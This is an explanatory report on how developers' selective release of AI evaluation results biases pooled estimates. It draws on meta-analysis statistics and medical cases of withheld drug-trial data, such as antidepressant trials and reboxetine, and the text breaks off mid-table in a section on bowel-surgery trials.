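# Withheld AI Evaluation Results and the Bias They Cause in Cross-Company Syntheses

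## How missing results shift a pooled estimate

A developer, meaning any company or institute that builds AI models, runs many tests on each model. Some measure how well the model does useful work, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. Others measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or misbehaviour, such as how often the model deceives its user. The developer then decides which results to release. Anyone assessing how capable or dangerous AI models are across the industry has to combine the results that several developers released into a synthesis, such as a leaderboard, an index, a cross-company report or a formal statistical average. If the released results differ systematically from the withheld ones, the synthesis is wrong, and nobody can work out by how much from the released data.

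Medicine has the longest experience with withheld results. Drug trials, like AI evaluations, have sponsors with a stake in the answer. Most of the theory comes from medical statistics and from survey research, where the missing results are the answers of people who decline to respond.

### What a meta-analysis computes

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of one question into a single number, the pooled estimate. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), in the handbook of the health research reviewer Cochrane, describes the standard two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the analyst reduces each study to an effect, such as the difference in recovery rates between patients who did and did not take a drug, and a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that effect. Small studies have large standard errors, and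 so do small AI tests. A model that passes half of 100 independent tasks has a success rate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05. With 25 tasks, the standard error doubles to 0.10.

In the second stage the analyst averages the effects, usually with inverse-variance weights. Each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

$$\text{pooled estimate}=\frac{\sum Y_i/SE_i^2}{\sum 1/SE_i^2}$$

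where $Y_i$ is the effect in study $i$. Suppose one study finds an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.2, and another finds 0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. The weights are 25 and 100, and the pooled estimate is 0.18, much closer to the more precise study.

That calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which is usually taken to assume that every study estimates the same underlying quantity and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary from study to study. It estimates the variance of the true effects and adds it to each study's own variance before taking the inverse, which makes the weights more equal. If the true effects in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2, the small study's share of the weight would rise from 20% to 38%, and the pooled estimate would rise from 0.18 to 0.21. Deeks and colleagues don't recommend either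 method for all cases, but they warn that when publication bias has made the results of small studies differ from those of large ones, a random-effects analysis makes the effects of that bias worse.

Many syntheses do none of this and give every result the same weight. The same arithmetic of missing results applies to them.

### Four ways a result goes missing

An entire study can go unpublished. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) reviews investigations that took studies from ethics committee listings, conference proceedings and submissions to regulators, then checked which had been published in a journal. Studies with statistically significant or "positive" results were published more often, and published randomised trials showed larger effects on average than unpublished ones. The resulting distortion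 is called publication bias. A developer that tests a model and never reports the results leaves the same kind of gap in the evidence.

A study can also be published without some of its outcomes, which is selective reporting if the omission depends on the result. The largest comparison that Page and colleagues cite, of 227 trial protocols with 333 matching articles, found that the articles omitted 7% of the planned primary outcomes and 19% of the secondary ones. A later check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals found no results for 42% of the outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance. Researchers may also report only that a difference "was not significant", without a figure that a meta-analyst could enter. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release, can likewise omit a test, or state that the model stayed under some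 danger threshold without giving the score.

Raw data can be missing even when a summary is public. In medicine, these are individual participant data, the records of each person in a trial. The closest equivalent in AI is the set of transcripts behind a published success rate. Page and colleagues describe work in which researchers could make the same pain treatment look effective or ineffective depending on which journal articles, conference abstracts, regulatory documents and individual participant datasets they used. If the teams that share their raw data got different results from the teams that do not, a synthesis of the shared data has data availability bias.

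The last case is a participant that withdraws. Clinical trials lose patients to follow-up, and a careful report at least gives their number. In a joint assessment of several AI developers, the participant is a whole company, which might withdraw after seeing its draft results. If the terms let it leave without disclosure, the public isn't told that it took part. This is worse than an ordinary gap because readers of a report on three companies have no reason to look for a fourth, though they would notice if only nine of ten promised tests appeared.

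### The bias of the released average

For all four cases the size of the error follows from one short piece of algebra. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ be all the results that exist, and let $R_i$ equal 1 if result $i$ reaches the public and 0 if it does not. The average of the released results is the sum of $R_iY_i$ divided by the sum of $R_i$. Divide top and bottom by $N$, subtract the average of all the results, and the error is

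$$\frac{\overline{RY}}{\overline{R}}-\overline{Y}=\frac{\overline{RY}-\overline{R}\,\overline{Y}}{\overline{R}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{\overline{R}}$$

where a bar marks an average over all $N$ results. The covariance on top is positive if high results tend to come out, negative if low ones do, and zero if there is no linear association. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the identity in this form and points out that it is exact. It needs no assumption about probability, because the right-hand side only rewrites the left.

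Usually one wants the bias to expect from a given habit of release, before knowing which particular results come out. Give each result a chance $p$ of release in place of the yes-or-no $R$, and the expected bias is approximately

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p)}{\overline{p}}$$

or in words, the covariance of the result with its chance of release, divided by the mean chance of release. In 2020 Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gave the same expression for surveys, with the covariance split into a correlation and two standard deviations. For a weighted average it still holds, so long as every average in it uses the same weights.

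The error also equals the share of results that are missing times the gap between the released average and the missing average. Suppose four developers' models misbehave in 2%, 4%, 6% and 20% of test runs, so the true average is 8%. If the fourth developer withholds its result without saying so, the released average is 4%, half the true value. A quarter of the results are missing and the gap is 16 percentage points, so the error is 4 points.

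If the chance of release does not depend on the result, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. If a developer published a random tenth of its test results, outsiders' estimates would be noisy but unbiased. The bias is the covariance divided by the average release rate $\overline{p}$, so a low rate magnifies any bias there is. Bethlehem also shows that the bias cannot exceed the standard deviation of the results times $\sqrt{1/\overline{p}-1}$, which is 0.82 standard deviations when 60% respond and more than 8 when 1.3% do. Calculating this limit requires knowing how many results exist. Survey researchers normally know how many people they asked, but outsiders seldom know how many AI test results there are.

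### A worked example

Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and a large number of studies estimate it. Their estimates vary by chance, forming a bell curve centered on 0.20. By convention, a positive estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Suppose also that research teams release all significant positive results and one in five of the rest.

With a standard error of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.196, almost equal to the true effect, so 516 of every 1,000 studies clear it, with an average estimate of 0.277. The other 484 average 0.118, and the teams release 97 of them. The public therefore sees 613 studies, which average 0.252.

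With a standard error of 0.2, the cut-off rises to 0.392. A study's estimate now has to be nearly twice the true value before its team is sure to release it.

| Per 1,000 studies of a true effect of 0.20 | Standard error 0.1 | Standard error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant positive studies | 516 | 169 |
| Their average estimate | 0.277 | 0.499 |
| Other studies | 484 | 831 |
| Their average estimate | 0.118 | 0.139 |
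| Studies released | 613 | 335 |
| Average of the released studies | 0.252 | 0.320 |

The covariance formula gives the same figures. When estimates follow a bell curve, the covariance between an estimate and the event of clearing the cut-off is the standard error times the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. For the larger studies, this is 0.1 × 0.399. Clearing the cut-off raises the chance of release from 0.2 to 1, so the covariance between the estimate and the chance of release is 0.8 times that, or 0.0319. Dividing this by the mean chance of release, 0.613, gives a bias of 0.052. For the smaller studies, the bias is 0.0403 divided by 0.335, or 0.120.

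The same release habit adds about a quarter to the apparent effect in the larger studies and 60% in the smaller ones. When the standard error is 0.05, almost every study is significant, so the teams withhold almost nothing and the released average is 0.202. Several of the statistical tests for missing studies are designed to detect this pattern, in which smaller studies show larger effects.

The example also supports the warning about random effects. Suppose teams ran equal numbers of the two study sizes in the table, and an analyst pools all the results they released. Inverse-variance weights give about 0.26. Equal weights, which random-effects weights approach as the estimated variation between studies grows, give about 0.28. Neither estimate is close to 0.20, because both methods can average only the released results.

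### More results of the same kind

Collecting more results does not reduce the bias if they pass through the same filter, because the covariance and the mean chance of release stay the same. Only the standard error of the pooled estimate shrinks. In the example with a standard error of 0.1, ten released studies give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.31, which still includes the true value. A hundred studies give 0.23 to 0.27 and a thousand give 0.246 to 0.258, and both of these intervals exclude it. To reduce the bias, a larger share of results has to be released, or release has to depend less on what the results are.

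Vaccination surveys provided an unusually clean test of this because they could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14 points. An online panel of about 1,000 people, which the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points at that date, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

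When the population is large, even slight selection can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Meng estimates that in a big survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would have been about as informative as a random sample of 400. There are far fewer AI evaluations than American voters, so the effective sample size would shrink less, but the bias also comes from a correlation between results and whether they are reported.

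A biased estimate can still show the trend correctly if the bias stays constant. In the vaccination surveys, the errors were a few points in January and grew through the spring. The error can grow even if developers don't change which results they release. Suppose they release 90% of safety tests that find no danger and 50% of those that find one. If 1% of all tests find a danger, 0.6% of the released tests do, and the difference hardly matters. If 50% of all tests find a danger, 36% of the released tests do, so the synthesis is 14 points too low. A synthesis of AI dangers could therefore be quite accurate while models are harmless and become less accurate as they become dangerous, which is when people would want to rely on it.

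*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination paper, objects that the correlation behind these calculations cannot summarise whether a survey suits a given purpose, such as tracking a trend, and that it does not account for errors other than sampling bias. The second objection also applies to AI evaluations. Meng himself restricts the identity to cases where the recorded values can be trusted. If a model has seen the test questions during training, its score is inflated whether or not the developer released every score it had, and the covariance formula does not account for that inflation.

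### When the missing values explain their own absence

Weighting can correct for some missing results, depending on why they are missing. The least harmful case is data "missing completely at random", where the cause is unrelated to anything of interest. A more common assumption is that data are "missing at random", which means that once the analyst accounts for known differences, the chance of getting an answer no longer depends on what the answer is. Sverchkov notes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most survey corrections rest on this assumption and that it fails in many practical situations. If the dependence remains after every available adjustment, the data are "missing not at random".

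If small developers publish fewer tests than large ones and also build weaker models, the plain average of published scores is too high. An analyst who knows every developer's size can remove this bias by giving small developers more weight. But if small developers also withhold their worst scores, their published scores are too high as well, and giving them more weight brings more of that bias into the average.

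The Census Bureau survey shows how much bias can remain after an adjustment. In one March 2021 wave, people with no more than a high school education made up 14% of respondents but 39% of American adults. Weighting closed that gap completely, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination. Respondents may have differed from non-respondents with the same schooling, or there may have been some other error. An analyst with only the survey data could not have known that any error remained. An analyst of AI results is in the same position, because there is no official count and no close counterpart to the regulator's files that eventually filled in the record for antidepressants.

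### Which way the bias runs for AI tests

In medicine, the usual worry is that missing results make treatments look too good, but they can also make an effect look too small (Cochrane, 2021). For AI, the direction of the bias depends on the kind of test, because an unfavourable result, meaning one its holder would rather not show, is a low number on some tests and a high number on others.

| Kind of test | Unfavourable result | Pooled estimate if developers withhold it | Why a developer might release it anyway |
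|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low score | Too high | To look candid |
| Dangerous capability | High score | Too low | To look powerful, or candid |
| Misbehaviour | High rate | Too low | To look candid |

Taken together, withholding produces an industry that looks more capable and less dangerous than it is, and better behaved.

The last column usually gets too little weight. A model that excels at finding software flaws is alarming, but it is also an impressive product, so a developer courting investors or government customers may be glad to announce its score. A developer may also earn more trust from researchers by publishing an embarrassing finding about its own model than by publishing a spotless report. If such motives dominate, more dangerous results are more likely to be released, the covariance changes sign, and the pooled estimate is too high. We can't determine the direction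 of the bias for any particular test from incentives alone.

Both motives can also apply at once, at different parts of the scale. A developer might publish moderately alarming findings and withhold the one that would lead a regulator to intervene. The covariance could then be close to zero and the average about right, even though the most serious result is missing. Someone who reads a risk report to learn the worst that any current model can do would not find it in the average, even an unbiased one.

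### Gaps with innocent causes

Not every blank is a withheld result. The developer may never have run the test because of its cost, or the benchmark may be out of date. The developer may also regard the details of its testing set-up as a trade secret, or judge that a full account of a test on biological weapons would help someone build one.

The bias formula has no term for motive, though, so results withheld for innocent reasons can still bias an average. If developers stop reporting a benchmark because their best models now get nearly everything right, the missing scores are high and the average on that benchmark comes out too low. When cost limits what developers release, release depends on their budgets, and so perhaps on the strength of their models. Weighting can correct for this if the analyst knows the budgets. Trade secrets seem harmless when they cover only the method and the developer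 still reports the score. Hazardous details are a harder case because more dangerous findings contain more to withhold, so a developer acting entirely in good faith can produce the same covariance as one that is hiding something.

To tell withheld results from those missing for other reasons, an outsider needs to know what the developer planned to test before it saw the results. Medical reviewers compare a trial's protocol or registration with the published report. If they can't find either, they judge whether the trial probably measured the missing outcome. Page and colleagues use the example of shoulder disorders, where pain is the defining symptom, so a trial report with no pain results is suspicious. A comparable sign in AI would be a system card that omits a test the developer reported for its previous model. The developer may have dropped the test because it was expensive or old, and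 without a recorded plan, an outsider can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a score it disliked.

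## Antidepressant trials: published results against the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. The protocol it files sets the main outcome and the method of analysis before anyone has seen the results. After the trial, the company submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analysis. The agency's written reviews therefore provide a record of these trials that is separate from the medical journals.

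Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles on antidepressant trials with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. The reviews covered 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, and included 74 short-term trials against placebo with 12,564 patients. Reviews for four of the drugs were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained paper copies for the other eight under the Freedom of Information Act. The team searched databases and reference lists for an article matching each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer by certified mail if they found none.

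The researchers used the FDA's verdict on each trial. The FDA judged a trial positive if it had succeeded on the main outcome named in its protocol. Most of the trials it judged "questionable" had missed that outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones. Few journal articles identified the main outcome, so the researchers used the first comparison with placebo in the results.

| FDA verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article found |
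|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153.

The team measured the benefit in each trial as the difference between the drug and placebo averages, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The pooled estimate was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35) from the FDA's figures for all 74 trials, and about a third higher, at 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45), from the journal articles.

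### Unpublished trials and changed outcomes

The FDA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much publication bias and selective reporting each inflated the published results. The FDA's results give a pooled estimate of 0.31 for all 74 trials and 0.37 for the 51 published ones, so publication bias, the absence of the other 23 trials, accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation. The journal articles give 0.41 for the same 51 trials. Selective reporting, the difference between what the articles reported and what the FDA found, therefore accounts for about 0.04.

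The first of these matches the rule that the error equals the missing share times the gap between released and missing results. The unpublished trials included 27% of the patients and had a pooled effect of 0.15, which is 0.22 below that of the published trials. Multiplying 0.27 by 0.22 gives 0.06.

Most of the second kind of distortion presumably came from the 11 trials whose articles contradicted the FDA. In all 11, the drug had not significantly beaten placebo on the outcome in the protocol. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. A reader with only the article could not have spotted the substitution.

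The inflation varied considerably between drugs. The effects and percentage increases below come from Turner and colleagues, who calculated the increases from unrounded effects. The trial counts come from *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, a 2012 reanalysis of their data by Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud.

| Drug | Trials | Unpublished | Effect, FDA | Effect, journals | Increase |
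|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion SR | 3 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Citalopram | 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Duloxetine | 8 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Escitalopram | 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Mirtazapine | 10 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Nefazodone | 6 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Paroxetine | 16 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Paroxetine CR | 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |
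| Sertraline | 5 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Venlafaxine | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine XR | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |

The trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) and controlled-release paroxetine were all published, yet the journal articles still overstate how well both drugs work. Counting unpublished trials would not have revealed this bias.

Because the inflation was uneven, it also changed how the drugs ranked. Trinquart and colleagues ranked all 12 with a network meta-analysis, which compared them indirectly through their trials against placebo. On the journal data, mirtazapine tied for first, with a 30% probability of being the best drug. On the FDA data, it fell out of the top three and the probability was 7%. When they used journal data for mirtazapine and FDA data for the other drugs, the probability rose to 81%. It had been lower with journal data for every drug because some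 of the inflation cancelled out in the comparison. A company that reports selectively therefore gains most in a ranking where its competitors report everything.

A few missing trials can be enough to distort a ranking. Venlafaxine had only one unpublished trial out of six, yet it ranked first when its data came from journals and the other drugs' data came from the regulator's files. The plots normally used to detect missing studies showed no sign of a problem for any of the 12 drugs. Statisticians have since used the same data to test corrections for this bias, as in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

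### Newer drugs

Fourteen years later Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. There were 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of them positive. Articles reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared in journals as the failures they were. That is 47%, against 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts 4 of 37 older trials here, where the original paper has 3 of 36.)

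Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two were published only in a combined article, which led with a significant result for the two trials together. The article handled patients who dropped out differently from the method in the protocol. Pooling the FDA's figures for the same two trials gives an effect of 0.10, which chance could easily explain.

The pooled estimate for the newer drugs was 0.24 from the FDA's data and 0.29 from the journals. The inflation had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, but it had fallen less as a proportion of the FDA's figure, from about 32% to about 21%.

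Some of that fall may be due to larger trials rather than more candid reporting. The median trial grew from about 148 patients to about 440, although some of the extra patients were taking comparison drugs or doses that the FDA did not approve. As in the earlier worked example, withholding inflates the average less when trials are larger. If chance error shrank as expected with the growth in trial size, the inflation would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.06 even if companies' release practices had not changed. The share of negative trials reported as negative is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on trial size in this way. The odds that a negative trial was reported honestly rose by a factor of 6.6, but this estimate rests on few trials, and its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 26.

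The improvement also varied widely by drug. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, whose effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's files and 0.28 in the journals. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two most recent drugs, the articles' conclusions matched the FDA's on every trial, and the two sets of estimates were nearly identical.

In one check, the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, and the inflation disappeared, with both sources giving 0.33. This doesn't show that the published results were unbiased, because the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by how well they did in trials. Restricting the analysis to those doses removes many of the failures from the FDA's side of the comparison too.

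New rules on registering trials and reporting their results took effect between the approvals of the two groups of drugs. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major role in the change, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought much of it about anyway.

### Reboxetine

Assessors had to get the missing results for reboxetine, an antidepressant sold by Pfizer, from the company itself. *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, 2010) reports that the United Kingdom, Germany and several other European countries had approved the drug from 1997, while the United States declined to in 2001. Its three authors worked at the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), an independent foundation that assesses treatments for the main decision-making body of Germany's statutory health insurance.

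Before IQWiG uses a manufacturer's unpublished data, it asks the manufacturer to sign an agreement. The company must list every trial of the drug that it sponsored, published or not, supply full documents on those IQWiG selects, and allow IQWiG to publish the results. These terms stop a company from handing over only the unpublished trials it likes. Pfizer did not supply a complete list, but IQWiG knew there were more trials because review articles mentioned them. It counted at least 16 trials, with about 4,600 patients, and had no access to the data on almost two thirds of those patients. In its preliminary report, IQWiG declined to draw any conclusion about the drug's benefit or harm.

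Pfizer's refusal was then widely publicized, and the company provided most of the missing study reports, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Study reports are much more complete than journal articles. Across 16 of IQWiG's drug assessments, they gave complete information on 90% of the items assessors needed, compared with 46% for journal publications, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

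With the new material, *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) could analyse 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of these patients had been unpublished, as had data on 86% of the patients in the placebo comparisons.

The effect on the estimates is clearest for remission, meaning that a patient's depression score had fallen below a set level by the end of the trial. The remission analysis included seven placebo-controlled trials, only one of which had been published in full. In that trial, 48% of patients on reboxetine and 27% on placebo reached remission, so the odds were 2.51 times as high with the drug. Across all seven trials, the rates were 43% and 39%. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.51, so the data no longer ruled out the drug having no effect.

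| Comparison | Published data | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit against placebo | Reboxetine better | No significant difference |
| Benefit against SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed antidepressants | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse |
| Patients with side effects, against placebo | No significant difference | More on reboxetine |
| Patients who quit because of side effects, against placebo | No significant difference | More on reboxetine |

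Withholding results can hide a harm even when the withheld results are no worse than the rest. Adding the unpublished trials showed that patients on reboxetine quit over side effects more often than patients on fluoxetine. The rates were fairly similar in the published and unpublished trials, so this change in the verdict did not come from a biased selection of trials. The published trials had been too small to establish the difference.

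Another manufacturer, Essex Pharma, had also refused to give IQWiG data on mirtazapine, and it too relented after the publicity. The extra data didn't change IQWiG's preliminary conclusion. A refusal to share results is reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what the results are.

*Reboxetine* (2011), in the government bulletin *Drug Safety Update*, summarised a British and European review that disputed the verdict on reboxetine. The reviewers objected that the German team had left an important trial out of its efficacy estimate as a statistical outlier. In that trial of 52 hospital inpatients, 20 of 27 responded to reboxetine and 5 of 25 to placebo. When the reviewers added it and other early trials, the odds of a response were 1.47 times as high on reboxetine as on placebo (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.97). They concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks.

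Eyding and colleagues had reported the inpatient trial separately. Their method ruled out pooling trials whose results differed too much, and their protocol had named hospital treatment as a possible reason for such differences. Both sides accept that reboxetine did better in inpatients, so the dispute is largely about whether to pool them with other patients. The two sides differ less on the size of the publication bias than their conclusions suggest. The one fully published trial in the German pool gave an odds ratio for response of 2.47, far above even the regulators' more favorable estimate of 1.47.

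The finding that reboxetine is worse than SSRIs may be less secure. *Allowing for non-adherence to treatment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial that found only weak evidence of very small differences between reboxetine and the SSRI citalopram after six weeks. More patients stop taking reboxetine, so counting patients with missing results as non-responders can make it look less effective than it is.

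### How much the correction matters

Turner and colleagues found that each of their 12 drugs still beat placebo when they pooled its FDA trials, although the effects were smaller than in the published results. They warn against reading one non-significant trial as proof that a drug fails. A quick calculation supports this warning. In a trial of 150 patients split evenly between drug and placebo, the standard error is about 0.16. A drug with a true effect of 0.31 would then reach significance slightly less than half the time, close to the success rate the FDA recorded, so the negative trials are roughly what one would expect from modestly effective drugs and small trials.

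Doctors need to know the size of the benefit to weigh it against side effects. Some critics think even the corrected benefit is too small to matter. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites an analysis of FDA trials of six antidepressants in which the drugs beat placebo by less than 2 points on the Hamilton scale. On that scale, most of the reboxetine trials counted a score of 10 or below as remission. Whether a 2-point benefit is worthwhile is a clinical question, and correcting for missing trials can't settle it.

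The inflated figure also leads researchers to plan trials that are too small. A trial needs about 190 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41. If the true effect is 0.31, it needs about 330, and with 190 its chance of detecting the effect is only 56%. Researchers who rely on the journals will therefore run more trials that fail, and if those also go unpublished, the published estimate will stay inflated.

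The FDA's files also have limits as a standard of comparison. They cover company-sponsored trials of drugs that reached the market, most of which lasted a few weeks, and Turner and colleagues used them only for efficacy at approved doses. They contain few trials that compare rival drugs directly. Turner's team concede that the method of analysis a company agreed with the FDA isn't necessarily the best one. Turner's team also left out articles covering several trials at once, so they probably classed some trials as unpublished when the results had appeared in such articles.

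The comparison is still valid even if the FDA's 0.31 isn't the true effect of antidepressants in ordinary practice, because it needs only a record of the same trials, analysed by a method chosen before anyone saw the results. The journals overstated the effect of all 12 drugs relative to that record. The comparison can't identify who was responsible, since companies may have withheld papers or journals may have rejected them.

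### A list held outside the company

Unlike journal readers, the FDA had a list of the trials that companies had to register and the results of each trial, analyzed by the method in its protocol. The list showed that 23 trials were missing from the journals. The results were needed to calculate how far their absence had moved the average, and to identify the 11 articles that reported a trial's outcome differently from the FDA's files. The list alone would not have revealed those 11, because the trials had been published.

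IQWiG had no such list for reboxetine. It found no eligible trials in public registries or on the websites of the European and American regulators, and the regulators that had approved the drug had not made their full assessments public. IQWiG relied on passing mentions in review articles, and then on a list from the company whose drug it was assessing. Eyding and colleagues were only "optimistic" that they had found nearly all, or perhaps all, of the relevant trials.

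## Meta-analyses of raw patient data that some trial teams did not share

A company's study report gives reviewers more than a journal article does, but its main results still come from the company's own analysis. Some meta-analysts therefore ask trial teams for their individual participant data and reanalyse every trial by the same method. Tierney, Vale and colleagues (2015) describe the advantages in *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials*. Reviewers can define an outcome the same way in every trial, recover outcomes that the articles left out and use longer follow-up. They can also examine whether a treatment works better for some kinds of patients, which trial averages seldom show.

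Raw data also let reviewers check how a trial was run. In the records of a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, reviewers found that every new patient for about six months had gone into the chemotherapy group because the radiotherapy equipment was unavailable. They removed those patients because their treatment had not been assigned at random. More often, reviewers put patients back in. Tierney and colleagues describe 14 cancer meta-analyses covering 133 trials. In 69% of the trials, the original teams had left some patients out of the analysis. Restoring about 1,800 patients usually made little difference. In soft tissue sarcoma, though, the estimated reduction in the death rate with chemotherapy fell from 15% to 10%, and the evidence for any benefit weakened.

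Because of these advantages, many researchers call raw-data meta-analysis the gold standard. But raw data are available only if the trial team agrees to share them, whereas anyone can use a published average.

### A second selection

A trial has to pass two filters to enter a raw-data meta-analysis: the reviewers must find it, and its team must share the records. Its chance of inclusion is

$$p = p_{\text{found}}\times p_{\text{shared}}$$

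where $p_{\text{shared}}$ is the chance of sharing once the reviewers have found the trial. The earlier bias formula applies to this product.

Data availability bias can skew a meta-analysis in either direction, as Ahmed, Sutton and Riley (2012) explain in *Assessment of publication bias, selection bias, and unavailable data in meta-analyses*. Teams with disappointing results may be more likely to have lost or destroyed their records, which makes the shared trials look too favourable. Teams with good results may withhold their data because they plan to publish more from them, which has the opposite effect.

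Suppose half of all trials of a drug have favourable results, and reviewers find 90% of those but only 50% of the others. Favourable trials then make up 64% of the trials they find. If teams share data from 70% of the favourable trials found and 40% of the others, favourable trials make up 76% of those with shared data. If teams instead share data from 40% of the favourable trials and 72% of the others, the proportion is 50%, which matches the true proportion only because the bias in sharing happens to cancel the bias in finding trials.

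Contacting trial teams can also help reviewers find trials that never reached a journal. Tierney and colleagues described 11 cancer meta-analyses in which 45 of the 120 trials were unpublished or had appeared only in less accessible places, such as conference abstracts and journals in other languages. In one of these meta-analyses, on radiotherapy after lung cancer surgery, the fully published trials suggested a death rate 13% higher with radiotherapy, which could have been chance. With all the trials included, the increase was 21% and the confidence interval excluded zero. However, only 9 of the 31 raw-data meta-analyses that Ahmed and colleagues surveyed included any unpublished or less accessible trials.

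### How often teams share their data

Ahmed and colleagues looked at 31 meta-analyses of randomised trials published between 2007 and early 2009. Of the 30 that reported how many trials had supplied data, 14 had obtained all the data they asked for, and 20 had obtained data from at least 80% of the trials.

Nevitt, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval*, examined 760 meta-analyses from 1987 to 2015, including some of non-randomised studies. Only 25% had raw data on all eligible patients, and 43% had data on at least 80%. These percentages are minimums, because a third of the meta-analyses did not report enough to calculate the share. Among the 503 that did, 37% had data on all eligible patients and 64% had data on at least 80%, which is close to Ahmed's figure, although Ahmed's team counted trials rather than patients.

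Reviews with fewer eligible studies were more likely to obtain all the patient data. Of those with two to five studies, 71% did, compared with 6% of those with 21 to 30. The odds of obtaining at least 80% of the data were about three times as high when reviewers offered contributors authorship or membership of a named group. Nevitt and colleagues found no good evidence that retrieval had improved over time. Their own epilepsy group obtained 83% of the data it sought up to 2005, but 65% between 2012 and 2015.

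Reviewers who study prognostic factors, which predict a patient's outcome, may have more trouble getting data. In *Individual participant data meta-analysis of prognostic factor studies*, Abo-Zaid, Sauerbrei and Riley (2012) examined in detail nine such reviews that had searched the literature for studies. In none of them did the reviewers get all the data they sought, and the share of studies that supplied data ranged from 32% to 88%.

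A high retrieval rate may be a sign of a poor search, since reviewers who ask only teams they expect to cooperate will seldom be refused. Huang, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution and Epidemiological Characteristics of Published Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*, surveyed 829 meta-analyses, of which 60% obtained raw data from every study they had identified. The figure was 38% among those that had searched systematically. The paper's counts imply that it was 92% among the rest, which had searched selectively or did not explain how they searched.

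The reasons for missing data are often unclear. For at least some studies, 60% of the 571 incomplete reviews in Nevitt's survey reported only that the data were unavailable. Investigators could not be reached in 18% of the incomplete reviews, refused in 13%, and had lost or destroyed data in 11%. Refusals, lost files and unanswered emails might all depend on a study's result. A quarter of the incomplete reviews did not acknowledge that the missing data might cause bias.

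### Seven trials of bowel surgery

After removing part of the bowel, a surgeon can join the small intestine to the colon with staples or hand-sewn stitches. If the join leaks, the patient can become dangerously ill. Huang and colleagues describe a Cochrane review in which Choy and colleagues identified seven randomised trials comparing the two methods and obtained raw data from three.

| Trials included | Odds ratio for a leak, stapled against handsewn | 95% confidence interval |
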